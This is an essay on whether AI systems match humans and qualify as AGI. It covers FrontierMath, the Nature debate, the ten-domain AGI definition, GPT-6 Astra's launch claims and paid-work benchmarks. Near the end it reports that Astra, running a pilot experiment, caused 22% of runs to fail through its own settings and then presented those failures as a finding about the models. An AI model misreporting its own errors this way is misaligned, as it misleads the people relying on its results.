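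The correction makes high scores possible, but it can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, as well as the two or three it got credit for, it would have scored only about a third on the new set. Correct answers did sometimes go uncredited. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a January 2026 case in which a fault in the grading program affected five OpenAI models that had solved the problem.

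OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has privileged access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%), so this model showed no sign of having benefited from the access. The same comparison would be more useful now for Astra. Astra scored 40 out of 41, so it missed at most one of the withheld problems, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for its result.

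FrontierMath's Tier 4 doesn't appear to have a human score. The closest thing to one is from a competition on the easier tiers, which Epoch AI held at MIT and described in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

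The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, the model Epoch AI compared them with, solved 22%, or five problems. The eight teams together solved 35%, but that combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. No team had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects, so a well-chosen team would probably score a little above 19%.

Epoch AI also adjusted the human scores for the mix of difficulty in the full test, which raised them to between 30% and 52%. I wouldn't rely on this range, because the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, although it scored 19% on the full test. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor, the range should be about 15% to 27%.

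The time limit probably hurt the teams more than the model. A team of five had roughly one person-hour per problem, far less than the several hours a typical problem requires. The competition also took place before the correction, so some of the 23 problems may have been faulty. The competition supports rough parity in 2025 between o4-mini and small teams short on time, on problems chosen partly to suit the teams' knowledge.

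A fair human baseline for Tier 4 would need specialists in each problem's field, given days to work and paid accordingly. Astra can solve almost all of these problems (it scored 97.6%), but we can't tell how it compares with mathematicians until someone collects that baseline. As with the expert estimate for MMLU, no single person could match a panel with the right specialist for every problem. Such a panel might do as well as Astra, though far more slowly.

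### From set problems to research

FrontierMath, like MATH, marks only the final answer, which the model submits as a short program. The answers are hard to guess blindly, but a model can sometimes find one without understanding why it is right. It might compute the first few cases, see a pattern and assume it continues. A mathematician would have to prove that it does, and the proof is usually what other mathematicians want.

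Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a newer, harder test called FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. Mathematicians have written the statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Using open problems also greatly reduces the risk of contamination, since there is no known solution for a model to memorise.

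A test of open problems can't have an ordinary human baseline. People have solved none of them, so a system that solves one beats the human score of zero. The solution would be a contribution to mathematics, but it wouldn't show parity with mathematicians, who may have spent their time on other problems.

OpenAI's prime-number result is an example of such a contribution. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped reduce it to 186. No student in a mathematics contest could be expected to do this, and very few professional mathematicians could. It was still progress on a question people had already decided was important.

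People also chose the problems in all these tests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of unsolved problems, which working mathematicians propose and an editorial board accepts only if they are interesting enough. Much of a mathematician's skill lies in judging which conjecture is worth a year's work, or noticing that a slightly different question has a better answer, and a system could get full marks at every IMO without having to do either.

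The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's count, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Part of the rise may have come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit that they use AI. It is also seldom clear from an acknowledgement whether the AI chose the question or only helped to answer it.

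## Arguing from test scores to AGI

People who say that AGI has arrived often point to exam results. A system has solved problems that few people could solve, so it must be at least as intelligent as people are. This inference takes four steps:

1. The system does as well as people on certain tests.
2. Those tests measure the abilities they are named after.
3. A high score means the same for a machine as for a person.
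4. Together, those abilities amount to general intelligence.

If any step fails, the scores don't establish the conclusion, although it could still be true.

The argument is several years old. In 2023 Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* claimed that AI had already achieved generality. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result showed intelligence or a weakness in the test. Psychologists have argued over similar questions about human intelligence tests for a century, but according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated without referring to that literature.

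### The case in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the best-known recent version of the argument in a *Nature* essay of February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who co-authored the Turing test studies.) They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and conclude that current language models meet any reasonable version of it.

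Chen and colleagues build much of their case by rejecting requirements that people don't meet either. According to Erika Johnson's summary of the essay for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation, as in a Turing test. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third.

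Chen and colleagues also argue, in passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We infer that a colleague understands a problem from what she says and does, without looking inside her head, and they think the same kind of evidence should count for AI. They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already supplied.

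Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good performance on tests with intelligence, and of weakening the definition of AGI until current systems meet it.

### From scores to abilities

Many comparisons with people are unsound, but some, such as Gemini's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, hold up well. The evidence also comes from different systems, which is a harder objection to answer. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, while a special version of Gemini Deep Think won the confirmed olympiad gold, so these results don't show that a single system can do both. The best reply is that newer models probably can, which anyone with access could check by giving one model all the tests.

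It is more doubtful that the tests measure what their names suggest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that developers train models on the benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. They also cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately after researchers removed essential information, yet gave unstable answers when the questions changed slightly. If a model makes the right diagnosis without seeing the scan, its score on the full question is poor evidence that it can read scans.

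Human intelligence tests have faced a similar criticism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". If intelligence tests can only be checked against each other, they could all be missing the same thing.

The best reply is to vary the tests. A shortcut that works on multiple-choice medical questions is unlikely to help with an olympiad proof or an unfamiliar game, so a model that does well on all three probably has some real ability. The case is stronger if the model still does well when the questions are rewritten. This is a good reply for abilities that have been tested, and current models do well on a wide range of tests, but it doesn't address abilities that all the tests leave out. Those abilities matter more when the conclusion is about *general* intelligence.

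### What a score means for a machine

A driving examiner sees perhaps half an hour of driving, in daylight, on local roads. The licence also covers motorways at night, because people who can pass the test can nearly always learn to drive in those conditions. A person's score on one intelligence test is likewise evidence about abilities that the test didn't measure. Ilić and Gignac (2024) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* that people with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster processing speed.

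This inference is much less safe for a machine. A person who could prove olympiad theorems would almost certainly remember tomorrow what you told them today, but a language model may be able to prove the theorems and still not remember. Capabilities do tend to rise together across language models, as larger models are better at most things, but comparing models with one another won't reveal an ability they all lack.

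Chen and colleagues could accept this and recommend testing more abilities directly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. It would be rash to conclude that the pigeons reasoned about the pictures as a person would.

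Their more recent example compares how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final rating as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even if the uncertainty was flagged in the input. A test that marks only the final rating would miss this difference, but one that also asked for a confidence level, or accepted "can't tell" as an answer, would catch it. The example is therefore a strong argument against relying on one measure of behaviour, but a weaker one against relying on behaviour at all.

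The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the essay at Daily Nous, goes further and argues that intelligence can't *consist* of producing the right output. In principle, he says, a big enough look-up table could produce the right response to any typed input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He accepts that the table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin thinks the size doesn't affect his point about what intelligence is.

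He seems to be right about that, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of intelligence. No real machine could store an answer to every question, so one that handles new questions well must be doing something other than looking up answers. Maudlin replies that language models show that an unintelligent system of practical size can do this, but his reply assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

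His better argument is that we should use everything we know about how a system came about. We already know that a person who answers well has a human brain and grew up among people. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it has had far more opportunity to absorb the form of a good answer. The same answer should count for less when it comes from the model. How much less depends on how similar the question is to the training data, and the difference should be fairly small for a newly written olympiad problem.

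Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, argues that statistical prediction of the next token fully explains what language models do, so we don't need to suppose that they also understand. But knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it found a particular proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a pupil found one. Bergen himself told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

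The two sides disagree mainly about this third step. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also doubt the tests, but better tests would not satisfy them, because they think similar behaviour alone reveals nothing about the processes behind it. Chen and colleagues think a large and varied body of behaviour is enough evidence, as it is for people.

### Which abilities count as general

The two sides also disagree about what AGI means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues redefined it. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, which is about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. But this charge is weak, because Legg's other definition, based on the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is close to the one in the *Nature* essay.

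A more serious problem is that they don't apply their own definition consistently. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that they start with nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics object that language models have no bodies, they answer that requiring one is "anthropocentric", citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not reduce his intelligence, and an imagined alien that communicates only by radio. These examples show that something can be intelligent without moving, but not that it can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can, because some of those tasks involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, makes the related complaint that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

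Chen and colleagues treat independence similarly. They accept that language models don't form their own goals or act unprompted, but compare them with the Oracle at Delphi, which only answered questions. That is a reasonable defence of calling a model intelligent. But an oracle doesn't do "almost all cognitive tasks" if those include deciding what to work on, or noticing without being asked that a project has gone wrong.

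Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no choice of tasks is neutral, because every definition of AGI reflects a view of what is worth doing. Leaving out physical work, for instance, treats mental work as more important. Some definitions are still better than others, but since none is neutral, people who claim AGI should say which abilities they count. The most detailed list so far comes from a group that includes Marcus.

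### Ten domains and one average

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They take the abilities they test from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate. They group these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

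The table gives their scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in points out of ten, next to two imaginary systems.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
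| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **90%** | **90%** |

Systems A and B have the same total score, but they would perform very differently at work. Suppose you teach both of them your company's new invoice layout on Monday. On Tuesday, System B makes occasional mistakes, while System A retains nothing from the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar case, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, to warn that the total can mislead. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

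A geometric mean would show the gap. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. System A would score 0% and System B 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a less drastic method, combining several kinds of average that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees. GPT-5 scores about 24% by this method, although its ordinary average in that paper is 58%, one point above the published total.

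The weights also matter. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points from those two domains, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. The choice of domains can have an even larger effect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, that were in an earlier version of the theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a chatbot that scored zero on these and perfectly on everything else would get 50%.

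The ten-domain list has an advantage over a collection of exams. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that psychologists had already settled the list's structure, so nobody can drop a domain because a favoured model does badly in it. The paper also finds that the ten-domain definition doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions and doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough.

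A score of 100% also requires more than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would miss both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" in every domain they test. There is also no fixed set of questions. Evaluators choose the tests for each ability and can mark the answers themselves, so two careful evaluators could give the same model different totals.

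In August 2026 the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no official score seems to exist for any newer model. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 57% shouldn't be quoted as the current state of AI. Its successors would very likely do better at visual tasks and at reasoning about new problems. Their scores on memory storage are harder to guess, because developers have mostly worked around the problem. A model can keep a long conversation in view, or search a file of old notes, without learning anything permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that make a system look more general than it is. A reliable file of notes may still be good enough for someone who only wants the invoices laid out correctly.

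### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

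The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The proposed tests include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, in which a machine must go into an ordinary home and make coffee, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The comparison has no Astra results for the imitation game or the Lovelace test, so it relies on earlier GPT models for both. Astra has not been tested directly on some of the other proposed abilities either.

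Astra clearly passes the first step on some tests. The best example is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, at least when Astra can use its developer's memory features. It falls short on others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI reports a score of 57.2% with tools, well below the roughly 90% that experts score in their own fields. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. That same month OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof. Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

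The evidence on errors is also mixed. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal tests and 51% on tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. The two sets of tests must be measuring different things, so anyone claiming that Astra is as reliable as a person would have to specify which measure they mean.

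ARC-AGI-3 offers better evidence than most exams on whether Astra's success means what a person's would, because the model leaves notes. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand of its own. One note gives the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded. Astra usually needed fewer moves than the human baseline, which counts against the idea that it won by brute force.

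Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize foundation, says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This is consistent with the foundation's decision not to claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover only a few of those skills. It plans to study open-ended innovation for its next tests.

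Whether Astra is AGI therefore depends on the definition. It qualifies by the standard of the *Nature* essay, but so did the models of February 2026, which means Astra's launch wasn't when AI first met that standard. Nobody has shown that Astra meets ARC Prize's definition. Nobody has published a score for it under the ten-domain definition either, and a zero for memory storage would limit it to 90%. The memory features that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't necessarily earn it any of those ten points, because they preserve its reasoning during a game but may not result in lasting learning.

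Forrester, a research and consulting firm, thinks that critics are changing the standard for AGI. Marcus helped to write the ten-domain definition but answered Huang with a different list, ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight of them would count as strong evidence of generality, but Forrester says that several look more like superintelligence than AGI. The complaint has some merit, because a claim of AGI is hard to test when a critic switches standards, just as it is when an executive names none. But Astra has no published result that meets either of Marcus's standards, so the switch doesn't make Huang's claim any stronger.

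### The clause in OpenAI's contract

For a time, an independent panel of experts might have had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft, a major investor, a share of its revenue. Under terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, the payments would last until the panel verified a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected the successive wordings, quotes a term under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first.

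The terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, so an outside check made sense. But the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports from 2024 that the two companies had thought of AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A panel using the profit standard would have relied on financial records more than benchmarks. Under a cognitive definition, it would have had to decide which abilities to test and whether a system with no lasting memory could pass.

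In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reads those words as the end of the "until AGI" clause. Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

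When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI was here, the revenue payments no longer depended on whether he was right. Under the 2025 terms, the panel would have had to accept or reject a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

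## Testing systems on paid work

A panel judging whether OpenAI had reached AGI could also have looked at which jobs its systems could do. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test," which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. On a strict reading, the test counts only whole jobs, so a machine that did nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's work would add nothing to the total. Running the full test would mean trying machines in thousands of occupations.

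The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a smaller test. A judge designs several days of work, which an AI system or a skilled professional does on a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

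The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance. Ng objects to fixed benchmarks because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and because each one covers only a small part of intelligence. His test also includes a period of training, so a system without lasting memory would probably fail. But he doesn't specify a margin, or how many judges and jobs the test needs. A judge who sets call-centre work learns only how well the system does that work. A claim about work in general would require many such trials, each comparing the system with skilled people working for days.

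The tests researchers have run so far use fixed tasks, which are easier to set and mark. The best scores on these tests range from 12% to 83%.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems directly with professionals. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each, 44 in all. People with at least four years' experience in those occupations, and 14 on average, turned their own past work into 1,320 assignments. Each assignment has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product from a professional. The work takes a person about seven hours on average.

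Other professionals in the same occupation grade the 220 public assignments by ranking unlabelled products from people and models. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The style can still reveal that a product came from a model. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83.0% for GPT-5.4. That is well above the mark for parity, which is somewhat over 50% because ties count in the model's favour. For example, if two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and so match or beat the other 55% of the time.

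Scores on the public assignments may now overstate the models' ability. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has tested newer models on the original assignments and on an extended set that it keeps private. It doesn't use OpenAI's panel of graders, so its scores aren't comparable with the 83.0%.

| Model | Original assignments | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
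| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models do worse on the extended set, which might be harder. But extra difficulty alone would probably leave the models in roughly the same order, whereas Claude Fable 5 moves from last to first. Perhaps developers had tuned the other models more closely to the public assignments, or the new assignments happen to suit Claude Fable 5. The figures are also rough, because a second page, Mercor's *GDPval*, gives the highest score on the 220 public assignments as 79.9%.

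A win rate doesn't tell an employer how much time a model would save. Suppose a professional tries the model first, checks its product, and does the whole assignment again if the product isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time spent checking, *w* is the chance that the product is good enough, and *H* is the time a professional needs to do the work alone. Patwardhan and colleagues put *H* at 404 minutes and *R* at 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than a professional, but using it this way would have saved only about 11% of the professional's time.

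With these figures, a model has to succeed at least 28% of the time to save time. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the professional slower. A model that succeeded 83% of the time would cut the total to about 180 minutes, including 109 minutes of checking. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the checker misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately large.

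### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a test from complete freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for online work, and bought samples of their past projects. After checking these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, game development and data analysis. The freelancers had taken 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

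The AI system gets the client's brief and the files that came with it. Human evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a product could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

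The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports July 2026 rates of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

An automation rate of 16.1% is a share of projects, and the share of spending that AI could replace may differ. The average project cost about $633 and the median only $200, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. If a system mostly completes the cheap ones, it replaces a smaller share of spending than its automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues measure the savings separately as "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if the cheapest acceptable producer, human or AI, did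 each one.

The human standard is also higher than typical freelance work, because the freelancers chose which past work to sell to the researchers and presumably left out their failures. A client who hires a freelancer risks getting poor work or no work at all. A system could therefore match a typical freelancer with an automation rate some way below 100%. To find out how far below, the researchers would have to give the same briefs to a second group of freelancers.

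### Three tests from 2026

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), at UC Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence, wanted realistic work that a program could grade. They asked experts for projects they had already completed, typically over days or weeks, and turned them into a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. It has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work, and 150 of the tasks are public. One group of tasks involves writing instructions for a machine tool.

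Scripts compare most of the AI's products with the expert's version. The most common rule has two stages. The script first checks that the product meets a basic condition, such as the cutting tool not colliding with anything, and scores the task zero if it doesn't. If the product passes, the script measures how accurate the finished part would be.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had the best result in the June 2026 paper, with full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 followed with 22.0%. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Models often wrote improvised scripts when an expert would have used specialised software.

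The 24.0% comes from long projects that the experts submitted, but PYMNTS applies it to jobs in general in its headline, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Most jobs also include many short tasks that AI may handle well.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe five categories of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

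Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because an employer would have rejected any of this work from an employee or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information even after being given many examples of Epoch AI's style. The scores come from one small organisation judging its own kind of work, so they may not apply elsewhere, such as in an insurance office. But Epoch AI knows exactly what it would accept from an employee, which outside graders have to guess.

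The lowest scores come from GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, law and finance, and gives models up to eight hours per task by default, according to the business site Under30CEO. In one finance task, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% overall. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

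The eleven fields have equal weight, so a model that scores zero in two of them must average almost 15% in the other nine to reach 12% overall. SemiAnalysis also notes that some models' safety filters lowered their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A model that declines a biology task gets no credit for it, even if it could have done the work, so scores in those fields depend on both what a model can do and what its filters allow.

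### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Where the system finds what it needs | What earns credit | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | In the request and its files | A win or tie against a professional | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Partly by gathering it | Each criterion met | 65% (October 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | In the task and its files | Full marks on a task | 24.0% (June 2026) |
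| Remote Labor Index | In the client's brief and files | Work that a client would accept | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | By searching a simulated workplace | Passing a task | 12% (November 2026) |

The differences in scores must come mostly from the tests, not the age of the models, because GDPx has the lowest scores even though it includes some of the newest models.

GDPval provides all the necessary context, which makes it easier than most office work. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular figures. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In many jobs, someone knows the missing information but hasn't written it down. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) had models build business software for a simulated client who gave a broad description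 and revealed the details only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best model, drew out only 65% of the requirements.

On GDPval, models did best on assignments that take a professional up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the assignments got longer. The average Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval assignment, which probably accounts for part of the gap between models' results on the two benchmarks. The kind of work also matters, because many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or graphic design, where a flaw is easy to see and hard for a model to fix.

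Strict marking lowers scores even when the work is mostly right. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a system meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If its reliability on each requirement rises to 99%, it will complete 82% of the tasks. A small improvement in a model can therefore produce a large jump in an all-or-nothing score, which may partly explain why the best automation rate rose so quickly. A person with 95% reliability would also complete only 36% of the tasks, so strict tests especially need a human baseline. Agents' Last Exam doesn't seem to have one, and Under30CEO doesn't mention one for GDPx.

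Srivastava and colleagues use an even stricter rule. A model builds each piece of software three times, and its score on each test case is the lowest of the three. If two versions scored 90% and the third didn't work at all, the average would be 60% but the official score would be zero. This rule suits a customer who needs the software to work the first time, but it would be too harsh for one who can try all three versions and keep the best.

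Graders also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two professionals gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is what would happen if each grader independently picked the wrong product in about 18% of comparisons. Win rates would then range only from 18% to 82%, even for models that deserved to lose or win every comparison. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, so the real graders' mistakes can't be spread evenly like this. Presumably they disagree mostly about close calls, not plainly bad work. Disagreement therefore makes small differences between good models hard to interpret, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

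Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. That is much higher than 71%, but nearly every product failed at the time, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of products would agree on 95% of them. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether evaluators agree on which products succeed. That agreement matters more now that the best system succeeds on about one project in six.

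The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This is sensible in a test meant to track progress, but the 65% therefore excludes work the models already do well. Sun and colleagues likewise chose their hardest tier from tasks that most systems fail completely. A low score on tasks chosen this way shows that the models still can't do some work, but not how much of a working week that work takes up.

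### One experiment, marked twice

In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, even though its own settings had caused them.

The mistake is real, but suppose, for illustration, that the marking scheme had ten criteria of equal weight. Astra asks a sensible question, picks suitable models, writes code that runs, saves the data, draws a clear chart, and meets three similar criteria. It fails the other two, which require settings that let the models answer and conclusions that follow from the results. With partial credit, it scores 80%.

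If the report is graded only on whether a research manager would accept it, it scores zero because its main finding is false. Fixing the report might not even save the manager 80% of the work, because someone has to notice the mistake, trace it to the settings, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

Averages across many tasks hide the same difference. With partial credit, a system that did 65% of each of 100 tasks would score 65% without finishing any. A system that did 65 of the tasks perfectly and left the rest blank would get the same score. Sun and colleagues report both the average with partial credit and the share of tasks that earned full marks. On their easiest tier, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness averaged 64.7% and earned full marks on 38.1% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, it averaged 11.2% and earned full marks on none.

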